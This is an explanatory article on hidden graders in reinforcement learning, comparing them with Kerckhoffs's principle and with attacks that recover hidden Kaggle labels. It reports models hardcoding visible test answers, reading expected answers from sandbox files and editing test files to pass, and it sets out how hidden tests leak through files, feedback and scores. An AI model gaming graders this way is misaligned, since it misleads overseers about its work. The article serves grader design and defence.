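# Hidden Graders and Kerckhoffs's Principle in Reinforcement Learning Environments

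## What a grader is and which parts of it can be hidden

After a language model has been pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it tasks such as writing working software, solving mathematics problems or doing office work. The model attempts tasks, and a program called the grader scores the attempts. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score, so designers usually hide part of the grader from it, such as the tests or the expected answers, and sometimes hide the whole program. Whether this protects the score depends on which part they hide and how the model could learn about it.

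### The training loop

An environment is a task together with its tools, files and grader. The policy is the model being trained, which turns a task into actions. A rollout is one attempt by the policy at a task, from prompt to final score, and the reward is the number the grader returns for that attempt. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at the companies that build environments for them. They describe unit tests and judges as two common kinds of grader. A judge is a second language model that marks the work against a rubric.

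A lone reward is hard to use, because 0.5 may be a fine score on a hard task and a poor one on an easy task. Many training methods therefore have the policy attempt the same task several times and compare the scores. In one widely used method, GRPO, each rollout *i* in the group gets an advantage

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

where R_i is its reward, and R̄ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update then shifts the policy's weights so that the actions in a rollout with a positive advantage become more likely and those in a rollout with a negative one become less likely, in proportion to A_i.

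In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model with groups of 16 rollouts. Suppose the reward is either 1 or 0. If four of the 16 succeed, the formula gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 get the same score, there is nothing to compare, so Zarov and colleagues drop the group.

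The formula doesn't depend on how a rollout got its score, so a cheat that works where 15 honest attempts fail is reinforced as strongly as the method allows. Environment builders accept tasks on which this could happen. Several of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain set the minimum pass rate for a usable task at 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

### A task with three visible tests and ten hidden ones

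Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a year and a month and returns the number of days in that month. The prompt shows three tests: January 2023 has 31 days, April 2023 has 30, February 2024 has 29. The grader also runs ten hidden tests, tests whose inputs and expected answers the policy does not see. February 1900 is among them. An honest solution states the calendar rule:

```python
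def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
        return 29 if leap else 28
    return 30 if month in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31
```

The other program is a table of the visible answers:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    answers = {(2023, 1): 31, (2023, 4): 30, (2024, 2): 29}
    return answers[(year, month)]
```

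If the grader ran only the visible tests, both programs would earn full marks. The table would then be an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task the designer intended.

Real models write such tables. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models programming problems with up to three visible tests and hid the rest. For a problem about sums over a list, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that checked for the two visible inputs, returned their expected totals, and returned zero for any other list. For another problem, it wrote a general algorithm that mishandled overlapping intervals but passed because no visible test contained an overlap. Khalifa and colleagues count only the first program as reward hacking, but both would fail hidden tests, so a failure on hidden tests does not by itself identify a cheat.

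The calendar function has an honest mistake of its own: treating every fourth year as a leap year, which goes wrong for February 1900. What each program earns depends on how the grader combines the tests. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard reward for code. For a program C and tests with inputs I_j and expected outputs O_j,

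R(C) = 1 if Exec(C, I_j) = O_j for every test j, and 0 otherwise,

where Exec(C, I_j) is what the program outputs on that input. A designer could also pay the share of tests passed. If four of the ten hidden months happen to have 31 days, the scores come out as follows.

| Program | Visible tests passed (of 3) | Hidden tests passed (of 10) | Reward if all must pass | Reward as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
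| Full calendar rule | 3 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Every fourth year a leap year | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Table of visible answers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Same table, 31 for anything else | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.54 |

The strict reward gives an honest near miss the same score as a table. The share gives them different scores, but it also gives 0.54 to a program that implements almost none of the calendar's rules. If the other attempts in its group crashed, that program would have the highest advantage.

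### The parts a designer can hide

The grader in this example has five parts that a designer could keep secret, and hiding one does not hide the others.

- Test inputs, here the ten months. A policy that knew them could add ten rows to its table, though it would still have to work out the answers.
- Reference answers, the expected outputs or model solution that the grader compares work against. On many tasks this is the only secret of the two: a mathematics problem is its own input.
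- Grader code. It settles how the grader loads the function, whether the text "28" counts as the number 28, and what happens after a crash or a timeout.
- The scoring rule, meaning the weights, thresholds or rubric by which checks become a reward. In the table above it makes the difference between 0 and 0.54.
- The randomness used in a run, such as the seed that picks which tests to apply or the order in which a judge reads two answers.

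A designer can easily replace the randomness in a grader for every rollout. This makes it the part of a grader most like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known. The calendar grader could draw ten new months for each rollout from the 9,612 in the years 1600 to 2400. A lookup table covering all of them would be far longer than the calendar rule it replaced.

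Drawing fresh months, however, means the grader needs a program that computes the right answer for any month. That program is a complete solution, so the designer must keep it away from the policy. Uniform draws also tend to miss rare cases. Only six months in the pool are Februaries that expose the mistake about century years, so ten uniform draws include one of them about 0.6 percent of the time. Otherwise the faulty program gets full marks. The designer would have to weight the draw towards edge cases like these.

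Secrecy is weaker for tasks taken from real software on GitHub, because the fixes were public before the tasks were made. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base, into training tasks. The pipeline splits each merged change into a fix and a set of tests, restores the code to its state before the fix, and wraps the tests in one script whose pass or fail result is the reward.

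### Four routes to a secret

The simplest way for a secret to leak is through the files an agent can reach in its sandbox, the isolated computer where it works. Few of the files that reveal secrets belong to the grader. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes three cases in which a model printed a bug fix from a project's version history, copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder, and recovered code from a parallel source directory. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that building a project with the reference fix already applied can leave behind artefacts that reveal the solution. Setup scripts can also reveal answers. In an audit reported in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a judge flagged 24 passes on a benchmark of command-line tasks, and in eight of them the agent had read the expected answer, in plain text, in a script that prepared the task.

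Feedback during a rollout can also reveal hidden tests. Many environments let the policy submit, see a result and try again. A message such as "February 1900: expected 28, got 29" reveals an input and its answer, and with enough submissions the policy can collect all ten pairs. A count of passed tests reveals less, and a single pass or fail result reveals even less. Zarov and colleagues found that the feedback in SWE-rebench V2, an open collection of coding tasks, included the names of its hidden tests.

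A policy that never reads anything about the grader can still learn about it from the reward, because each update makes higher-reward behaviour more common. How much it can learn this way depends on how often the same secret comes up. The run by Zarov and colleagues lasted 200 steps, with 200 groups per step at the start and up to 900 later. At 16 rollouts a group, that is between 640,000 and 2.9 million scored attempts. These covered 30,509 distinct tasks, so the average task came up between one and six times.

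The policy therefore had perhaps a few dozen attempts at a secret specific to one task, such as the answer for February 1900. Even fewer of these produced a useful signal, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Some tasks were attempted more often than the average, because the run favoured tasks on which scores within a group differed. A secret common to many tasks is much easier for the policy to exploit. If graders across an environment reward the share of tests passed, returning the most frequent answer earns some reward on many tasks, and the policy can learn to do this without ever representing the rule in words.

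The last route is text that the policy saw in pretraining or can look up online. Pretraining supplies the calendar rule, which the designer wants the policy to use. If the task set was on the web when developers collected the training text, pretraining may also supply the answers, a problem known as contamination. A policy with a network connection can look up the answers. The Qwen Team removed later commits from the version histories of its training tasks, cut off the network wherever a task did not need it, and then reviewed rollouts. In 4.32 percent of them, the agent still retrieved a ready-made solution, such as the text of the original fix. Those rollouts passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. Retrieval may not explain the difference, because the tasks where agents looked for solutions may have differed from the rest.

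Public text also covers how graders work in general. In 8.78 percent of the same rollouts, the agent reasoned about the evaluation when deciding what to submit, such as whether the grader would overwrite the test files. These guesses may come from writing about benchmarks or from earlier training, and it isn't possible to tell which from a transcript alone.

A defence that protects one of the five secrets against one of the four routes may fail for another secret or route, so a hidden grader should be checked against all twenty combinations. For example, fresh random inputs help little if the policy can read the folder containing the reference program, and locking that folder does not stop the policy from learning the scoring rule from its rewards.

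### Training rewards and evaluation scores

Labs use environments both for training and as benchmarks, as Barber and Denain point out, and the grader's code may be identical in both. In training, the grader returns a score thousands of times and each score changes the policy, whereas in a one-off evaluation the weights stay fixed and people read the score.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for training and "cheating" for evaluations. It counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood the rules to be, because the evaluation then no longer measures what its designers think it does. The audit in *K2-Horizon* gives an idea of the size of this error. The model passed 500 of 712 attempts, or 70.2 percent, and counting the 24 flagged passes as failures lowered that to 66.9 percent. Another language model did the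 flagging, so the corrected figure is an estimate. In an evaluation the harm is limited to a misleading score, but *MiMo-V2.6* warns that in training the update can reinforce the exploit, so that scores rise without any improvement in the work.

Evaluations provide much of the evidence on hidden graders. The leaks they find carry over to training, but the rates of cheating they measure do not. If an agent finds an answer in a folder during an evaluation, a policy could use it in training too, and *Maco-RL* reports that models exploited reference implementations in both settings. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, where the policy could edit the test file, the models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, even though 1.2 percent of the examples they had learned from beforehand contained cheating. By the end, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96 percent of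 problems. An evaluation at the start would have found almost no cheating, so a low rate in an evaluation is weak evidence that a grader will resist cheating in training.

In a single evaluation, the model also can't learn about the grader through reward, unless somebody submits repeatedly and adjusts to the scores. Its knowledge of the grader must come from files, feedback, text or earlier training. Earlier training can be an important source. Khalifa and colleagues took models trained to pass by rewriting a test file and evaluated them on ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4 percent before this training to 41 percent after it. The cheating now consisted mostly of copying visible answers into the code, which the training environment had never rewarded.

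## Kerckhoffs's principle and the security case against hidden designs

A designer who hides parts of a grader has to decide which of them the reward may depend on, because some will leak. Nineteenth-century cryptographers faced a similar question and chose to depend only on secrets that are easy to keep and replace.

### From field ciphers to computer systems

Auguste Kerckhoffs, who taught German at the business school HEC Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal in early 1883. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect. The older method of coding them relied on codebooks, which listed secret equivalents for words. Every unit needed a copy, and an enemy who captured one could read all the traffic until the army printed and delivered a new edition.

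Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key, the short secret they combine with the cipher, without written notes and change it at will. An army that followed both rules could keep using its cipher tables after the enemy captured them, and if it lost the key it could agree on another.

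In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the idea to the maxim that the enemy knows the system. Under this maxim, designers assume that attackers know the design but need not publish it, although many people came to favour publication as well. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* traces the case for publication to a 1964 report by Baran at RAND, the US research institute. It adds that the National Security Agency, which resisted open cipher designs for decades, now encrypts classified information with a public cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard.

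Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extended the rule from ciphers to computers in general and listed it as one of eight principles, under the name open design. "The design should not be secret", they wrote, and protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed that page to computer security students. Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy (2008), in *Guide to General Server Security*, made the same rule part of NIST's advice: "System security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components."

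### Why a design makes a poor secret

Everyone who builds, sells or repairs a system learns something about its design, and every copy gives an attacker another place to look. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to try to keep any widely distributed system secret. Sharing a design also makes a leak more damaging, since one captured copy exposes every user. A grader may have only one user, the lab, but it can score thousands of tasks. A leaked answer, such as the number of days in February 1900, helps only with its own task, but if a single script grades every task and counts a crash as a pass, a policy that discovers this in one task can use it in all the others.

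Secrets also leak over time. An attacker can buy a machine and take it apart, run the software in a debugger, or bribe an employee. Despite these risks, a secret design has to stay secret for as long as anyone uses the system. Kerckhoffs could let a key expire because a tactical message loses its value within hours. Similarly, test inputs drawn for one rollout only need to stay secret until that rollout ends, but the grader's code has to stay secret for the whole training run, and for later runs if the lab reuses it.

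Replacing a leaked key only requires making a new one, but replacing a leaked design requires inventing another, testing it and getting it to every user. Similarly, a team that rewrites its grading code has to check it again against known good and bad solutions, and rewards from before and after the change may not be comparable. If the ten months leak instead, the team can draw new ones in a fraction of a second.

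A good key is also hard to guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine trying a billion every second would need around 10^22 years to try them all. Designs are much easier to guess, because engineers tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. For example, an unseen coding grader probably either requires all of its tests to pass or gives a reward equal to the fraction that pass.

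The last reason is scrutiny. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that if protection doesn't depend on a secret design, many reviewers can examine the design without weakening the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) add in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so hiding a flawed system leaves the flaw for someone else to find. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws that are found.

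Colleagues can review a grader. Publishing its code has a drawback that publishing a cipher doesn't, because text on the web can end up in the next model's pretraining data. A lab could therefore write its grader as though the policy had read the code, and have people try to break it, without publishing the code.

Machine learning also has a history of defences that only looked strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. Attackers usually find these changes by following the classifier's gradient, which measures how each part of the input affects the output. Seven of the defences relied on making the gradient useless or misleading, for example by adding a step that cannot be differentiated. The adversarial examples still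 existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them. The paper's adapted attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one in part. Researchers have since broken many other published defences by designing attacks specifically for them. Similarly, if a policy never cheats, the grader may be sound, or the policy may not have found its flaw yet.

### What obscurity can add

Some security specialists see value in secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that people used to military security often disagreed with open design. These people accepted that a mechanism must not depend on an attacker's ignorance, but some still wanted to keep the design secret because they thought this made an attack harder and, above all, more likely to be noticed. Hall and colleagues also concede that a system with good defences may be harder to attack if nobody outside knows how it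 works. They object to relying on this secrecy because doing so can give the owner a false sense of security.

The NIST guide recommends layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another. It also advises that breaking a system should take more work than the result is worth to the attacker. Hidden grading code can serve as one of these layers. If an agent has to search the sandbox for the scoring script, a monitor can catch the search in the rollout. This benefit disappears when the policy learns about the grader from reward alone, because no single rollout then contains anything that looks like a search. The argument about work is also weaker in training, because a wrong guess about the grader gives the policy only one low score, and the lab pays for the computation.

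In 2004 Swire, then a law professor at Ohio State University, tried to work out when secrecy helps. He started from two slogans that can't both be right in general, "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his article, he asked how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing is better when disclosure mostly helps defenders, as open-source programmers believe, and secrecy is better when it mostly helps attackers, as soldiers believe. Information that helps both sides a lot calls for careful sharing, and information that helps neither much is already close to public.

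On this model a lab looks rather like an army, because it knows who its defenders are and can show them the code without showing the policy. Disclosure to the policy therefore brings little benefit. But Swire thought that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and with little effort, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and ciphers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* describes a variable, L, that his draft uses for how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

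Reinforcement learning is repeated probing almost by definition. How much the agent learns from each attempt (L) depends on the feedback the environment gives, but it is rarely zero, and competitors have recovered hidden answers from leaderboard scores alone. A one-off evaluation is closer to Swire's first attack, at least for an agent that hasn't met the grader before. Secrecy can therefore be a reasonable layer of defense in an evaluation but a weak one in training, even with the same grader.

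### Two models of people gaming a score

Economists and computer scientists have formally studied hidden scoring rules applied to people rather than to RL policies. Their results appear to conflict because they depend on different assumptions.

The case for hiding how people will be assessed is old. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they didn't know which part of the syllabus the examiners would test. More recently, law schools cut their numbers of full-time students to raise the median test scores that a published ranking formula rewarded. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, asked when hiding the weights in a formula would stop this kind of behaviour.

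In their model an employer wants effort on two tasks and prefers it balanced. The worker finds one of the tasks easier, and only the worker knows which. For a worker who prefers task 1, efforts e₁ and e₂ cost ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where λ is at least 1 and measures how much harder task 2 is. The employer sees a noisy measure of each effort, x₁ and x₂, and pays by a linear formula. If λ is above 1 and the employer announces the weights, no menu of such formulas gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. So the employer tosses a fair coin, after the worker has chosen how to work, to decide between two formulas:

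w = α + βx₁ + kβx₂ or w = α + βx₂ + kβx₁, with k between −1 and 1.

A worker who dislikes risk will spread effort over both tasks as insurance against the toss. If r measures that dislike and the worker does put effort into both tasks, solving for the best choice gives

e₁ − e₂ = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k)).

The gap shrinks as r grows. With β = 1, k = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, a worker with r = 10 chooses efforts of about 0.24 and 0.16. Below r ≈ 1.6, the worker puts all the effort into the easier task, as they would without the coin.

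Choosing the pay formula by a coin flip costs the employer money, because workers want compensation for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some announced formula beats the hidden one if the worker has no private information about the tasks, if the worker's risk aversion is too weak to produce effort on both, or if the employer does not value balance enough. They also prove that hiding the formula wins in three extreme settings: when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, when risk aversion is high and the measurements contain little noise, and when the noise either is small or affects both measurements in nearly the same way. These results assume linear pay. If the employer could use arbitrarily complicated formulas, an announced one could match the hidden one's incentives at lower cost.

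The worker in this model knows both formulas and the odds but not how the coin will land, so the only secret is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. The result also depends on the worker being risk-averse. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has little reason to be risk-averse about its score because, apart from the rescaling within each group, training pushes up the average reward. If a judge randomly gives correctness and readability weights of 1.0 and 0.2, or the reverse, a policy that maximizes only the average will treat both weights as 0.6 and work on whichever quality is easier to raise. Random test inputs work without risk aversion, because a correct calendar function passes every possible draw of months, while a short table of answers fails almost all of them.

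Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, found that keeping a decision rule secret can hurt the institution that uses it. They modelled a bank that approves or rejects loan applicants, who can improve their apparent qualities at a cost but won't spend more than approval is worth to them. A bank that expects this behaviour raises its approval threshold to compensate. The paper defines the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when applicants must estimate the rule from examples, minus its error rate when they know it.

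One of the paper's simulations shows how a small misunderstanding becomes a large error. Scores follow a standard normal distribution, everyone at 0 or above will repay, and raising a score costs 1 per point. The bank should set its bar at 2, which only applicants at 0 or above can afford to reach. If the bar is public, the bank makes no mistakes. If the bank hides the bar and applicants believe it is 1.95, everyone with a true score between 0 and 2 falls short. The bank then rejects these applicants, 48 percent of the population, though all of them would have repaid. If applicants believe the bar is 2.05, only those between 0 and 0.05 give up, about 2 percent of the population.

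In the simulation, Ghalme and colleagues found a price of opacity of about 0.5 when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions. It levelled off near 0.3 at about 100 decisions, even though the applicants' estimates were very accurate by then. On 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points with few examples and still about 4 with 4,096.

Their main theorem concerns the set E of applicants whose outcome depends on whether they know the rule. If E's share of the population is more than twice the bank's error rate with a public rule, hiding the rule must increase the error rate. For each person in E, secrecy either corrects a mistake or creates one. The corrections can't outnumber the mistakes the bank made with a public rule, so if E is more than twice as large as that number, the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections.

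The theorem assumes that the bank designs its rule for applicants who know the rule, then hides it without knowing what they will believe about it. A bank that could predict those beliefs could fit its rule to them. Even without that knowledge, hiding the rule sometimes helped, giving a negative price in some of the paper's examples. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits this work as the first to show that the price can be positive in strategic classification. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies a repeated setting, where people respond to a weighted average of past rules. There, hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weighting, or by ten when γ = 0.9. Whether randomised rules do better is still an open question.

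The bank loses because good applicants have to act on a rule they can't see. A coding grader creates the same problem if it rejects the text "28" because it requires the number 28, but the prompt doesn't specify the type. Honest solutions that return text then fail, and rollouts that happened to guess the format get the reward. The prompt should therefore include everything an honest solution needs to know, even if the designer hides everything else.

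### A test for each hidden part

The reasons for trusting keys over designs suggest that a hidden part of a grader can serve as a key if it is hard to guess, easy to change, and specific to one task, so that learning it doesn't help the policy on other tasks. The designer should assume that the policy will eventually learn any other part.

| Hidden part | Hard to guess? | Cheap to change? | Specific to one task? | Treat it as |
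|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs, drawn fresh | Yes, if the pool is large | Yes | Yes | Key |
| Test inputs, fixed | Partly | Only if a program generates them | Yes | A password nobody changes |
| Reference answers | Depends on the number of possible answers | No, except by changing the question | Yes | A password nobody changes |
| Grader code | No | No | Usually not | Design |
| Scoring rule | No | No | Usually not | Design |
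| Randomness in a run | Yes, with an unpredictable seed | Yes | Yes | Key |

Fresh test inputs come close to a cryptographic key. There are about 1.8 × 10^33 ways to choose ten months from the 9,612 in the calendar example, roughly as many as a 110-bit key has values. Fixed inputs are easier to guess than this count suggests, because test writers favour the same edge cases, such as February 1900 for a calendar function.

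Reference answers vary more in how easy they are to guess. A long numerical answer to a mathematics problem is hard to guess, but the number of days in a month can only be 28, 29, 30 or 31, and a program that always returns 31 is right for seven months out of twelve. If an answer leaks, the designer cannot change it without also changing the problem, so each answer works like a password that lasts as long as the task does.

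A weight in a scoring rule is easy to edit, but changing it also changes what the training rewards, so a designer who thinks correctness matters most can't swap the weights every week to keep them secret. Some rubrics are specific to one task and so pass the third question, but a good rubric describes good work, which makes much of it easy to guess from the task. The designer would do better to make sure that a policy that can read the rubric could raise its score only by doing the work well. The same standard applies to grader code, and a grader can be designed to be safe even when its code is public.

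A run's random seed counts as a key only if nobody can predict it. A seed that the grader computes from the task's number or leaves at a default of 0 is the same in every rollout of that task, so it is part of the design.

Even a good key protects a grader less than it protects a cipher, because a nearly correct program often passes, while a nearly correct key decrypts nothing. A program that is wrong on a share p of the possible inputs passes n fresh tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the program that always returns 31, the probability of passing on ten fresh months is (7/12)¹⁰, or about 0.5 percent. If all 16 rollouts in a group submitted that program and the grader drew new months for each, at least one would pass with probability 7 percent, and a lone pass would receive the largest advantage the method allows. The designer can prevent such lone passes by drawing one fresh set for the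 whole group, since all 16 copies then pass or fail together and none gets an advantage over the others.

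## Hidden answers recovered from scores on competition leaderboards

When many attempts are scored against the same fixed answer, each score reveals a little of that answer. Machine-learning competitions have dealt with this problem for longer than reinforcement learning has. On Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, contestants receive the inputs of a test set without the correct labels and submit lists of predicted labels. Kaggle scores each list on one part of the test set for a public leaderboard, and uses the other part to decide the winner after the deadline. Contestants never see the correct labels, but each leaderboard score depends on the labels in the public part.

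### One answer at a time

Suppose the public part has 20 yes/no labels and the score is the exact share that a contestant gets right. She answers "no" to everything and scores 0.55, so 11 labels are "no". Then she changes her first answer to "yes". If the score rises to 0.60, the first label is "yes", and if it falls to 0.50, the label is "no". She tests the first 19 labels this way and works out the last by subtraction, because she knows how many are "no". Her 21st submission is perfect, without her having looked at the inputs.

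This kind of leak is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The 20 labels hold 20 bits. An exact score on them has 21 possible values, so it can reveal at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, and no method can guarantee finding all the labels from fewer than five scores. If Kaggle instead reported only whether all 20 answers were right, a random guess would have a 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of passing, and each failure would rule out only one possible list of answers. One guess would then reveal about 0.00002 bits on average.

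Finer scores leak faster. Many competitions use log loss, which asks for a probability p_i that each label is "yes" and charges more for confident mistakes:

L = −(1/n) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)],

where y_i is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Each "yes" label lowers the sum by the log odds, ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)). A contestant who sets the log odds to c, 2c, 4c, 8c and so on turns the labels into the digits of a binary number. With 20 labels and c = 0.00002, any two possible sets of labels give scores at least one millionth apart, so a score printed to seven decimal places reveals all 20 at once.

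*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) shows that a single score is enough to recover the test labels for many common loss functions, even if the organiser adds noise. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) recovered all 25,000 labels of one dataset with 5,000 queries. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) used log-loss scores to get a perfect result in the first stage of a real contest on cervical cancer screening, which put its entry fourth of 848. Kaggle meant that stage mostly to inform contestants, so the result did not decide the competition.

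### Random guesses and a majority vote

Rounding the score stops the one-at-a-time method on a large test set. With 1,000 labels, changing one answer moves the accuracy by 0.001, which disappears if the organiser rounds to the nearest percent. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works despite rounding. The contestant submits many random lists of labels, discards those that score below half, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each label. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) improves the attack by reversing every answer in a low-scoring list instead of discarding it, since a list that is 48 percent right becomes 52 percent right when reversed.

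The recovery rate follows from a short calculation. Write each label and each guess as +1 or −1, and let S be the number of right answers in a random list minus the number of wrong ones. S averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n, where n is the number of labels. Reversing the bad lists replaces S with its absolute value, which averages √(2n/π) if S is roughly normal. Spread over n labels, this gives each entry an average lead of

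δ = √(2/(πn))

towards the truth. For n = 1,000, δ is 0.025, so each entry is right about 51.3 percent of the time. After k submissions the vote on one label has an average lead of kδ and a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is therefore right with probability

Φ(kδ/√k) = Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 labels and 1,000 submissions this is Φ(0.798), or 78.8 percent. Discarding the low-scoring lists leaves about half as many votes, and the formula becomes Φ(√(k/(πn))), or 71.4 percent.

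| Submissions, for 1,000 labels | Labels recovered, discarding bad lists | Labels recovered, reversing bad lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 79% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 96% |

Zheng's simulation agrees with the formula: the reversing attack climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions on 1,000 labels.

The vote works even when scores are accurate only to within about 1/√n, here 3 percentage points, and the contestant can choose all the random lists before seeing any score. If scores are exact, changing one answer at a time is better, because it recovers every answer in 1,001 submissions. The vote does not help predict labels outside the public set. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public. The final vote did no better than a coin toss on the 8,000 private labels, although ordinary scoring on the public labels showed a large improvement.

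GRPO does something similar without anyone intending it, because it reinforces the better of several random attempts. A policy rewarded for the share of hidden tests it passes could therefore drift towards the answers to those tests, as the vote does, if it were scored on the same tests often enough.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less about each submission. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best score by more than a set step η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score again. After an attacker has scored 0.52, a random list scoring 0.51 gets the same reply as one scoring 0.40, so the attacker can't tell which lists to keep.

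The guarantee concerns the gap between the leaderboard's figure and the true error rate of the contestant's best submission so far, meaning its error rate on new data. After t submissions on n labels,

Pr(gap > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

The second term in the exponent limits how much information the replies can reveal. The reported score can improve only about 1/η times, so all the replies can be reconstructed from a record of when the score changed and its new values. This record takes at most (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η) bits. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, this is about 183 bits, too few to determine 1,000 labels.

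With the best choice of η, the error after k submissions is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under ordinary scoring, an attacker can force an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. No mechanism can do better than order √(log k / n). The constants matter in small contests. For a million labels, steps of 0.01 and 1,000 submissions, the inequality guarantees a gap below about 0.04 with 99 percent probability. For 1,000 labels and steps of 0.1, it allows a gap of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

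Zheng found two ways around related defences. The first defeats a version of the Ladder, also by Blum and Hardt, that sets its step from the difference between a submission and the previous best, so the step becomes tiny when the two are nearly identical. An attacker starts with half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero. If both changes are right, the score improves by 2/n while the step is only about 1.4/n, so the leaderboard shows every such gain. The second uses several accounts. The Ladder's error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and a contestant who opens a new account for each submission gets ordinary scoring back.

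Showing ranks instead of scores doesn't help either. In another of Zheng's attacks, the attacker submits random answers from one account, then uses a second account to submit the same answers with one changed. The account that ranks higher has that answer right. By alternating between the accounts and changing one more answer each time, the attacker can get every answer right without seeing a score.

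### Why real competitions show little of this

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions to check whether contestants were fitting their models to the public labels. If they had been, public scores would have been higher than private ones, especially near the top. In most competitions the two were close, typically differing by less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or a public part that was not a random sample of the whole. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Among the best tenth of submissions, the gaps were larger than chance alone would predict, but still small. The paper suggests at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

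The busiest contest in that study drew 35,247 submissions on 249,344 public examples. If one attacker had made all the submissions against yes/no labels, the formula above gives a recovery rate of 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But honest contestants submit models rather than random lists, and many of those models make the same mistakes. Blum and Hardt add that a contestant who reacts only to clear improvements is in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

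*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches that try many training settings and keep the one with the best validation score. It found some overfitting to those scores in about 40 percent of runs.

Reinforcement learning lacks most of Kaggle's protections against recovering hidden answers from scores. A task may have ten hidden tests rather than 10,000, and the training update reinforces a lucky guess as much as a sound method. The leak is limited because each task gets few attempts and each attempt returns little information.

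### Bits per rollout

How much a reply can reveal depends on how finely the grader reports. For ten hidden tests, the upper limits are:

| What the grader returns | Most it can reveal per submission |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on all ten | 1 bit |
| Number of tests passed | 3.5 bits |
| Which tests passed | 10 bits |
| The expected answer for each failed test | Every answer the program got wrong |

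A pass/fail reward reaches its one bit only when passing is as likely as failing. In general it carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

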